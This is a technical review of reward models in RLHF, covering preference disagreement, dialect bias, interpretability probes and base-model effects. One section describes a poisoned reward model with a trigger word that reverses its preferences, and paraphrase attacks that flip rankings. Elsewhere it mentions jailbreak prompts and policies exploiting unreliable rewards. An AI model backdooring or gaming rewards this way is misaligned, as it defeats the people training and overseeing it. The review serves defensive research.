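Comparisons record which response a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but a response that includes the information loses 80% of comparisons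 with one that omits it, so the reward model scores it lower.

No training method can fix this using such comparisons alone. Suppose half of users prefer response B to response A and half prefer A. B might be worth 3 units more than A to its supporters and 1 unit less to its opponents, which makes it better on average, or 1 unit more and 3 units less, which makes it worse. The labels are split 50–50 in both cases. Halpern and colleagues add that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.

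### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model could at least show where people disagree. In theory the score gap does this, since it is 2.20 when everyone prefers A with probability 0.9 and 1.05 when a fifth of them instead prefer B with that probability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked this on the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two datasets with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

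In Bradley-Terry reward models trained on all of the labels, a small score gap did not identify the divided pairs. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, was 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing. In practice, then, these reward models did not reproduce the pooled rate pair by pair, and they were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

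Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, has the model predict a range of possible scores for each response. In one version the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss when people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

In the other version, the model outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread across scores is meant to capture disagreement, so it should persist even with unlimited data.

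A single pair can't determine the spread, because a win rate of 0.74 could come from close means with small standard deviations or from distant means with large ones. The model has to learn the spread from how similar responses fare against many others.

To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. At first the models could infer from the prompt which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful text. The jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

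| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low estimate | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by low estimate | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

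The low estimate is the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below, so it penalises responses that one criterion favours and the other doesn't. When responses were ranked by mean score, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. Using the low estimate cut the ten-score version's jailbreak rate to 13.4%, a clear improvement on the standard model's 25.1%. The other version's rate fell to 20.3%, but its improvement on the standard model is within the margin of error for 187 pairs.

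The method also detected the conflict. The text explained 53% of the variation in scores when the mean-and-spread model was trained on both criteria, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. But the researchers had deliberately created a sharp conflict, and ordinary disagreement between people is harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues trained the mean-and-spread model on their datasets, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.57, and its accuracy was 53% to 57%, compared with 65% to 68% for Bradley-Terry models. Their own variant, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, recovered the lost accuracy and raised the AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.62.

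Knowing that a response is divisive doesn't show who wants it. In a toy problem with four kinds of annotator, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) found that distributional preference learning captured the uncertainty but couldn't separate the four sets of preferences. Ranking by the mean also doesn't help the minority in the 80–20 example, because A still has the higher mean.

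### Pooled and separate reward models compared

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared one pooled reward model with separate models for different tastes. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. To build the separate models, the researchers sorted raters into three clusters by the responses they had preferred, then trained one model per cluster.

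| | Pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Cluster 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Cluster 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Cluster 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Best-to-worst gap | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The 21-point gain in overall accuracy is too large to be chance, even though the test set of 15 raters has only about 240 comparisons. The separate models achieved it even though each trained on only part of the data. But they had an advantage, because placing a rater in a cluster requires some of that rater's own choices, which the pooled model never uses. If those choices included the test comparisons, the 67.9% is too high.

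The narrower gap is much weaker evidence. With about 80 comparisons per cluster and the same true accuracy in all three, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points, so a gap of 9.6 points is consistent with no remaining difference. The fall from 15.9 to 9.6 points could also easily be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't really test majority rule either, because the three simulated groups were the same size. Gopinadh and colleagues call cluster 1 the majority, but the clusters only partly matched the true groups, and cluster 1 became the worst-served cluster once the models were separate. The reward models were logistic regressions on fixed sentence embeddings, and the researchers didn't train a policy. The study usefully shows that mixing conflicting tastes can leave a model close to chance, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a real reward model.

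### The case for pooling

Some disagreement is error, and pooling is a good way to remove it. If each annotator independently picks the better response 80% of the time, a majority of five picks it 94% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled preferences ranks responses by their average value to people if the differences between people's judgments behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Pooling also limits the influence of extreme views, which the same researchers warn could be dangerous to cater to.

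Zhang and colleagues examined by hand small samples of pairs of responses that divided annotators, and often found several causes for one pair. Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Differences over the right amount of detail played a part in 38% and 44%, and unclear prompts in about a fifth. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from error, but much of it also doesn't force a choice between groups, because a chatbot can ask what an unclear request means, or give a short answer and offer more.

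In other cases a single deployed model has to choose, because it can't both answer a request and refuse it. Choosing at random would treat both groups equally, but neither could rely on the system. More complex voting rules don't necessarily help the minority. Halpern and colleagues recommend a maximal lottery for cases where majority preferences form a cycle, and in those cases it picks responses at random. In the 80–20 example, however, it would choose A every time, because A wins a majority vote. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always gives the same answer can't reflect a lack of consensus, but a developer may want that consistency in a safety rule.

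Even when a vote is the right way to decide, the labels used in pooled training may not represent the chatbot's users. If the group that prefers B supplies 20% of the labels but makes up 60% of the users, the reward model will still choose A, and it will be wrong for most users.

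## What do reward models represent internally about groups?

A reward model can be less accurate on a group for two reasons. Its hidden representation may not separate the group's better responses from its worse ones, or the representation may separate them but the reward head doesn't score them differently. Changing the head can fix only the second problem.

### From a group's representation to its scores

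With a linear reward head, the score is $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden representation, $w$ holds the head's weights and $b$ is a constant. Let $m_g$ be a group's mean displacement, which is the average hidden representation of its texts minus the average for equivalent texts from another group. The average difference in score is then

$$\bar r_g - \bar r_{\text{other}} = w \cdot m_g$$

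Mire and colleagues in effect measured this level shift, $w \cdot m_g$, for each model with a linear head when they scored the same answers in African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English.

Only the part of the displacement that lies along $w$ affects the score. Suppose the hidden representation has two entries and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. A displacement of $(4, -3)$ is 5 units long, so a classifier could easily tell the two groups apart, but it changes the score by $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. A displacement of $(-0.6, -0.8)$ is only 1 unit long but lowers every score by 1 point.

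If both responses in a pair carry the displacement, it cancels:

$$w \cdot (h_c + m_g) - w \cdot (h_r + m_g) = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

If only one response carries it, the gap changes by $w \cdot m_g$. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 point higher on average, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Accuracy is then $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. A dialect penalty of 1 point lowers accuracy to 50% on pairs where only the chosen response is in the dialect, and raises it to 84% on pairs where only the rejected response is. With equal numbers of both kinds, average accuracy is 67%, only 2 points lower than without the penalty.

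Level shifts therefore can't explain why reward models were less accurate when Mire and colleagues translated both responses into AAL. For that, the translation must have changed the difference vector $u = h_c - h_r$. In terms of these vectors, the earlier formula for accuracy, $\Phi(\delta/\tau)$, becomes

$$A_g \approx \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \bar u_g}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_g\, w}}\right)$$

where $\bar u_g$ is the group's average difference vector and $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of its difference vectors. Accuracy falls if the difference vectors get shorter, turn away from $w$, or become more erratic along $w$.

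A reward model receives only the text, so it can represent an annotator's group only if the group can be inferred from the text, such as from dialect in the prompt. Even then, a shift in reward that depends only on the prompt is the same for every response, so it cancels when responses are compared. To rank responses differently for different groups, the network has to combine the clue in the prompt with the content of each response before the reward head.

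### Dialect in hidden representations

Language models represent dialect internally. Yang gave nine instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the reasoning problems from ReDial in AAL and in mainstream English. A logistic regression predicted the dialect from the hidden representation at the point where the model gives its answer, and was right on 99.0% to 100% of held-out examples. When Yang fed in the text one character at a time, so that the usual division into words and word pieces could not reveal the dialect, accuracy was still at least 94.5% for eight models and 86.4% for the other.

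These were ordinary language models, not reward models. Reward models start from language models like these, so they probably represent dialect too. But a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether dialect affects the score. For example, a probe could detect the displacement $(4, -3)$ even though it would have no effect on the score. A probe can also detect a small but consistent difference when the vector has thousands of entries.

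Another of Yang's comparisons shows that the size of a displacement is a poor predictor of its effects. Of several ways of altering a text, including misspelling it and translating it into other languages, rewriting it in AAL changed the final-layer representation least but lowered the models' accuracy on ReDial by 3.1 points, compared with at most 1.2 for the other changes.

Yang also measured how training on each text would change a model. The gradient of the next-token loss gives the direction in which training would move the parameters. If a model learned mainly from content, two versions of the same problem should have similar gradients. Yang compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

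| Text compared with a mainstream English problem | Average gradient similarity, nine base models |
|---|---|
| An unrelated mainstream English problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAL | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capital letters | 0.34 |

Yang concludes that AAL text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated mainstream text. It was harder to predict, with a loss about 0.56 higher per token. But cosine similarity compares the directions of updates, not how much a model learns from them, and Yang trained no models. The next-token loss also depends on the exact wording, so different spelling or grammar should change the gradient even when the meaning stays the same. Deleting letters had almost the same effect as changing the dialect. Comparing two unrelated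 problems in AAL would help interpret the result. If their similarity were also about 0.57, the gradients would mostly reflect a shared style.

The result may not carry over to reward models. The Bradley-Terry gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected scores. If both responses are in AAL, any part of the gradient that the dialect contributes equally to both scores cancels out.

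### Weak updates from similar responses

That subtraction causes a different problem. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, found that a pair has little influence on training if the model represents its two responses similarly, even when the model ranks them wrongly. Write $s$ for the chosen score minus the rejected score. For a linear head, the size of the gradient is exactly

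$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = \big(1 - \sigma(s)\big)\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

The first factor is the prediction error and the second is the distance between the two representations. If the model scores the better response 2 points below the worse one, the error is 0.88, and if their representations are 1 unit apart, the gradient also has size 0.88. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points has an error of only 0.12, but if its representations are 10 units apart, its gradient is larger, at 1.2.

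For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the gradients, which is also proportional to the distance. Their proof assumes that if two responses have similar final representations, changing the parameters affects those representations similarly. This isn't guaranteed, since the network could compute the same representation for two texts in different ways. But they also measured the gradients directly, and among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients grew steadily with distance.

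On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. A correct solution looks almost the same as one with a single wrong step, while a refusal looks very different from a harmful answer.

Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\|h_c - h_r\| + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The training procedure treats this weight as fixed, so the model can't lower its loss by pushing representations apart.

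NormBT only partly evens out learning across pairs. A gradient step on the head moves $w$ along $h_c - h_r$, so it changes the pair's score gap in proportion to the squared distance between $h_c$ and $h_r$. With equal errors, the score gap of a pair 10 units apart would grow 100 times as much as that of a pair 1 unit apart without NormBT, and still 10 times as much with it.

Xie and colleagues trained two small models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, with and without the NormBT correction. The table gives RewardBench accuracy under the ordinary loss, then under NormBT.

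| Starting model | Training data | Reasoning | Chat Hard | Lowest of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4% → 80.7% | 40.4% → 39.8% | 40.4% → 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7% → 76.9% | 49.9% → 49.8% | 49.9% → 49.8% |
| Gemma, 2B | Skywork | 77.5% → 80.7% | 73.4% → 73.5% | 73.4% → 73.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Skywork | 67.1% → 74.6% | 78.3% → 78.7% | 67.1% → 74.6% |

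Reasoning scores improved by 3 to 8 points in all four cases, but in three of them the worst category was Chat Hard, which barely changed. On the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, one corrected model's accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%, so it still strongly preferred elaborate style.

These tests divide the data by prompt type or style, not by dialect, language or annotator, so they don't show whether NormBT helps minority groups. It might help if a reward model represents two responses in an unfamiliar dialect more similarly than the same two responses in mainstream English. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that reward scores were less spread out in Persian, Turkish and Hindi than in English, which could mean that the representations are closer together or that their differences point away from $w$. Measuring $\|h_c - h_r\|$ on Mire and colleagues' translated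 pairs would show whether the distances are shorter in AAL, without any new training.

NormBT's correction depends on the distance between two responses, which is the same whoever judged them, so it can't favour either side when annotators disagree about a pair. The correction may also do some harm, because it gives more weight to pairs of very similar responses. Such responses are often equally good, which makes their labels close to random.

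### What probes can read from a reward model

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MRMBench to find out which qualities of a response reward models represent. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier to predict a response's human rating from its hidden representation. The easier version has two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

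The best reward model in their list, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The small difference suggests that much of what the probes detect comes from the base model. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences well but struggle to capture all six qualities at once.

The classifiers for two very different reward models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, have the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, though in a different order, probably because both sets always predicted the most common label. RM-Gemma-2B's accuracies are 54.5%, 71.7%, 74.5%, 72.5%, 90.9% and 82.2%. Always predicting the most common label would give this average of 74.4% without any information about the responses. Compared with this baseline, GPM-LLaMA's representations clearly contain information about harmlessness (90.9% compared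 with 54.5%), but accuracy on the other five qualities is about the same as or lower than guessing.

Wang and colleagues also try to explain individual scores by clustering the representations of rated responses. They treat a new response's distance from a cluster's centre as a sign of how much its score relies on the quality associated with that cluster. But moving a representation at right angles to $w$ changes its distance from the centres without changing its score, so being close to a centre doesn't show that the score relies on that quality. The distances may still help identify responses unlike the rated ones, and Wang and colleagues report that using them as a measure of confidence improved the training of language models.

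Some reward models have separate heads for named qualities. ArmoRM has 19, and a further network decides from the prompt how much weight each one gets. These names make the scores look independent, but heads with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden representations, then

$$\text{Cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$$

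If two heads have weights $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, each head's score is one entry of $h$. When the two entries always rise and fall together by the same amount, so do the scores. A head named "safety" could then score polite, well-written answers highly because they are usually safe. To check whether it measures safety itself, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in safety and little else. A head trained on one group's preferences needs a similar check, because it might mostly measure qualities that every group likes.

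### What changes when researchers intervene

Reading a reward model's internal representation gives correlational evidence. Researchers have to change part of the model to find out whether that part affects its scores. Nadaf (2026) compared both kinds of evidence in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models.

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, builds its final representation by adding up the outputs of its components. In a 32-layer model, each layer contributes an attention block and a feed-forward block. The score is therefore a sum as well:

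$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \big(w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the input embedding. In the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the last feed-forward block made one of the ten largest contributions in at least 198 of 200 pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness.

Nadaf then used activation patching, replacing each component's output on the chosen response with its output on the rejected one and measuring the change in score. Components that contributed more to the score did not tend to have larger patching effects. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward block contributed most to the score (5.6 points), but patching the first block had the largest effect (30.3 points).

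The experiment used only three pairs per model. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses on Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, so a 30-point change probably means the patch broke the computation. All later layers depend on the first, and mixing one response's early activations with another's can produce a state that no real text would. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a large contribution as proof of a cause.

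Nadaf also added directions for concepts such as confidence and agreement to the hidden representation. Skywork's score rose linearly with the amount added, and for all six concepts the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and $w$. Adding a fixed-length vector just before a linear head would necessarily produce this pattern, so the test adds little information beyond the cosine. The directions also may not isolate the concepts, since adding "confidence" and "hedging" separately raised the score by similar amounts.

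A sparse autoencoder is a small network that gives a more specific breakdown of a hidden representation by rewriting it as a combination of a few features from a very large set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model called SARM around one. SARM converts the representation halfway through a language model into sparse features and puts the reward head directly on them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The score is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight.

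GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature based on texts that activated it. Some descriptions fit loosely. For example, the "ethical considerations" feature was active on a closing line inviting further questions, and the "derogatory and offensive" feature was active on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

Zhang and colleagues changed the head's weight on a single feature associated with safety. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for other responses barely moved. Changing the weight can affect only responses for which the feature is active, so the result shows that the feature is fairly selective. The result is more convincing because they chose the feature using RM-Bench and tested it on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2.

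SARM's largest version also scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above a conventional Skywork model (71.8%), so the interpretable design didn't reduce overall accuracy. Its worst category was still precise instructions, at 42.5%.

If researchers found a feature that was active mainly on dialect text, they could reduce a level shift by setting the feature's weight to zero. This would not improve accuracy on pairs where the feature is equally active for both responses, because its contributions to the two scores already cancel.

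*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also used sparse autoencoders, but to study rewordings that make a reward model reverse its preference. GPT-4o paraphrased responses until the ranking flipped. In another test, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. They also tested a poisoned reward model, trained to reverse its preferences when a trigger word appeared.

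They trained classifiers to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals, then tried two repairs. The first suppressed the features the changes activated most. The second learned a correction from all the features and added it to the score. The table gives results on harmlessness data. Before repair, the models ranked none of the altered pairs correctly.

| Reward model | Change | Classifier accuracy | Correct after suppression | Correct after learned correction |
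|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | Paraphrase | 94.6% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | Added phrases | 93.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Poisoned, 7B | Paraphrase | 92.7% | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| Poisoned, 7B | Added phrases | 98.2% | 50.4% | 92.0% |
| Poisoned, 7B | Trigger word | 92.7% | 95.1% | 21.3% |

The classifier could almost always recognise a paraphrased pair, but neither repair restored the right ranking in more than about a third of these cases. The features that identified paraphrasing were therefore not enough to correct the ranking. Suppressing these features also lowered the Skywork model's score on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%, while the learned correction did not lower it.

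The classifier may succeed partly by recognising GPT-4o's style, since the main comparison is between original responses and paraphrases that flipped the ranking. Adding paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged would show whether the features are related to the ranking change or only to the rewriting.

The same kind of classifier was right on only 50.9% of the Skywork paraphrases when it used raw hidden representations. Those representations may still have contained the information. The researchers averaged over all the words in a response, and a feature that is active on only a few words is easier to lose in an average of raw representations than in an average of sparse features.

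Dialect would fit well in these tests because it, too, changes wording while mostly keeping the meaning. Researchers could look for features that are active on AAL pairs that a reward model misranks but not on those it ranks correctly, then suppress those features and measure AAL accuracy again.

### Two theories about rare groups

Two theories suggest that a network may represent rare groups poorly just because they are rare. The first is minority collapse, which Cong Fang and colleagues proved in 2021 for a simplified classification network. In this network, the final-layer vectors are free variables with a limit on their size, and each class has one weight vector. Several classes are common and several are rare. As the common classes become ever larger relative to the rare ones, the weight vectors for the rare classes become identical, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart.

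The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models. A linear reward head has one weight vector for all inputs, so rare groups have no separate vectors that could merge. Chosen and rejected responses are also equally common, because every pair has one of each.

A similar simplification for preference pairs does predict smaller score gaps for rare groups. Suppose each group $g$ supplies a share $p_g$ of the pairs, the network can choose each group's difference vector freely, and a penalty $\lambda$ limits the vectors' size. With $w$ fixed at length 1, the best difference vectors lie along $w$, and training minimises

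$$\sum_g \left[p_g \log(1 + e^{-s_g}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}s_g^2\right]$$

where $s_g$ is the group's score gap. The minimum is where $p_g\,\sigma(-s_g) = \lambda s_g$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a group with 90% of the pairs gets a gap of 1.56 and a group with 10% gets 0.40. Both gaps have the right sign, but the smaller one is easier to overturn. If new pairs add random variation with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 94% for the large group and 66% for the small one.

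The main weakness of this simplified model is its assumption that the groups share nothing. Much of what makes an answer good in mainstream English also makes it good in AAL. If a real network represents those qualities in the same direction for both groups, it also learns about the small group from the large group's pairs. The harm from rarity therefore depends on how much the groups share.

The second theory comes from Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*. It proposes that reward models develop circuits, meaning sets of neurons that work together, for unusual preferences. Because few training examples use these circuits, they learn poorly and give unreliable scores, which a policy could exploit. Liu states the following bound on the error for rare cases:

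$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tail}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} + C\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{C}_{\text{tail}}|\,\log(1/\delta)}{N_{\text{tail}}}} + \beta\,\text{Div}(\mathcal{C}_{\text{tail}}, \mathcal{C}_{\text{head}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}$ is the error on common cases, $|\mathcal{C}_{\text{tail}}|$ is the number of circuits for rare cases, $N_{\text{tail}}$ is the number of rare training examples, and Div measures how differently the circuits for rare and common cases behave. $C$ and $\beta$ are constants, and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. Quadrupling the number of rare examples would halve the middle term.

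Liu gives no proof of the bound and no experiments. Even if it were proved, the bound wouldn't show that more circuits cause more error, because an upper limit can rise without the error rising. The evidence Liu cites for specialised circuits concerns rare words in language models. A rare preference can be expressed entirely in common words, so it need not involve the same neurons.

As a remedy, Liu proposes finding the neurons most active on rare cases, confirming their role by patching, and then generating training examples that activate them. Training could also penalise erratic activity, give rare cases more weight over time, or combine several models. Parts of the proposed loss require a target score for each response, which ordinary preference pairs don't provide.

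None of this evidence directly supports either theory in reward models. Xie and colleagues show that similar representations weaken learning, but not that rare groups have similar representations. Researchers could test both theories with fairly little compute by freezing a reward model, fitting a new linear head to some of a group's preference pairs, and testing it on the rest. If accuracy rose sharply, the representation already contained what the group's members prefer, and the original head was at fault. If accuracy stayed low despite plenty of training pairs, the fault would more likely be in the representation, as both theories predict. A few hundred pairs would be too few, because a head with thousands of weights could fit them perfectly and still fail on new ones.

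## How do the base model, its size and the reward head affect the worst group?

Much of a reward model's hidden representation comes from pretraining on ordinary text. Before training the model on preference pairs, developers choose which language model to start from, how large it should be, and how to turn its output into a score. Any of these choices could affect the worst group, but few studies change one while holding the training data fixed.

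### The base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The answers came from a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

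When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

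These ten models also differ in training data and size, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. They found it in the word probabilities of both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained reward models from the two instruction-tuned versions, using the same settings and preference pairs.

With 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified-Feedback, overcoming the difference took about 100,000 pairs. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma did and still differed from Llama at 106,000 pairs. Another team's reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, still differed clearly after more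 than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

The figure of 100,000 pairs is only a rough guide because it comes from just two small base models. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have kept the trained models closer to their base models.

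The experiment also measured how models rank words, not how often they agree with people. Nobody has tested whether people who care most about relationships agree less with Llama reward models. If they do, the effect is probably largest where preference data are scarce. Suppose the base model's initial preference counts for as much as 1,000 pairs. The score gap for some kind of text, after training on $n$ pairs of that kind, is then a weighted average of the initial gap $s_0$ and the gap $s$ that the pairs support:

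$$\frac{1000\,s_0 + n\,s}{1000 + n}$$

With 9,000 pairs in a dialect, the base model would supply 10% of the weight. With 100 pairs, it would supply 91%.

Some results from earlier sections compare the accuracy of different base models trained on the same pairs. On pairs where the shorter response won, Zhao, Cai and colleagues' Qwen model was 9 points more accurate than their Gemma model. In Xie and colleagues' runs with the ordinary loss, accuracy on the worst RewardBench category changed by 6 to 10 points when they switched between Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and by 17 to 33 points when they changed the training data. Which base model was better also depended on the data. These groups are types of prompts and responses, so the results could differ for groups of people.

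### Model size

The evidence is mixed on whether larger reward models treat groups more equally. In Gureja and colleagues' translated benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better in its worst language than an 8-billion-parameter one, but a 13-billion-parameter Tülu model did worse than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model far outscored a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models in each comparison also differ in training data, and sometimes in type.

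Mire and colleagues made a more informative comparison within one family, testing InternLM2 reward models with 1.8 and 20 billion parameters on African American Language (AAL). The larger model, with eleven times as many parameters, was more accurate in both AAL and mainstream English, but the gap did not narrow. Both models were 4 points less accurate on AAL. With 1,843 pairs, each drop probably has a margin of error of 1 to 2 points, so the test could have missed a small effect of model size on the gap.

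Christian and colleagues found that differences between base models may even grow with size. They compared three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, by giving each word the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The log ratio is the implicit reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. Multiplying by the average probability removes words that neither model would say. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap nearly always grew as either model got larger.

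This growth could simply mean that larger models are more certain of their one-word answers. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time. If Gemma's probability of the same answer fell from 4% to 0.4%, the score would rise from 0.51 to 0.93, although Gemma would rarely give that answer in either case. The comparison also uses language models that were not trained as reward models. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model on the same pairs and report each group's accuracy.

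### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model computes its score with a linear head, while an implicit reward model is a language model trained with DPO, which acts as its own reward model. Implicit models tend to be less accurate on new pairs, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Both types can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, so researchers can isolate the effect of how the score is computed.

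Suppose an explicit model takes one training step on a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, and only the head changes. The score of some other response, with representation $\bar h$, then changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, e\, \langle \bar h,\; h_c - h_r \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e$ is the prediction error on the training pair. The score rises if the new response's representation is more aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's, whatever words it contains.

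An implicit model gets its score from the language model's output layer, which has a separate set of weights for each token. Suppose the chosen response is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". If the hidden representations are fixed, the training step changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". For a token that is in neither response, such as "Sure" or "Nope", the score after a new prompt $\bar x$ changes by approximately

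$$\Delta r = \eta\, e\, \beta^2 \langle h_{\bar x}, h_x \rangle \big(\pi(y_r|\bar x) - \pi(y_c|\bar x)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the multiplier in DPO's score. The new token doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so "Sure" and "Nope" move by the same amount. The model has learned that "Yes" is better than "No", but not whether "Sure" is better than "Nope".

Razin and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. For pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training, an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the best linear separator of the training representations does. The theorem assumes fixed hidden representations, one-token training responses, a training set that both models can fit perfectly, and a small enough learning rate. The explicit model can still fail if the representations are poor,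 for example if "Sure" is not represented like "Yes".

With longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues tested this by training explicit and implicit models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four responses of each kind. When tested on paraphrases, the explicit models ranked all the pairs correctly and the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, averaged over four small language models.

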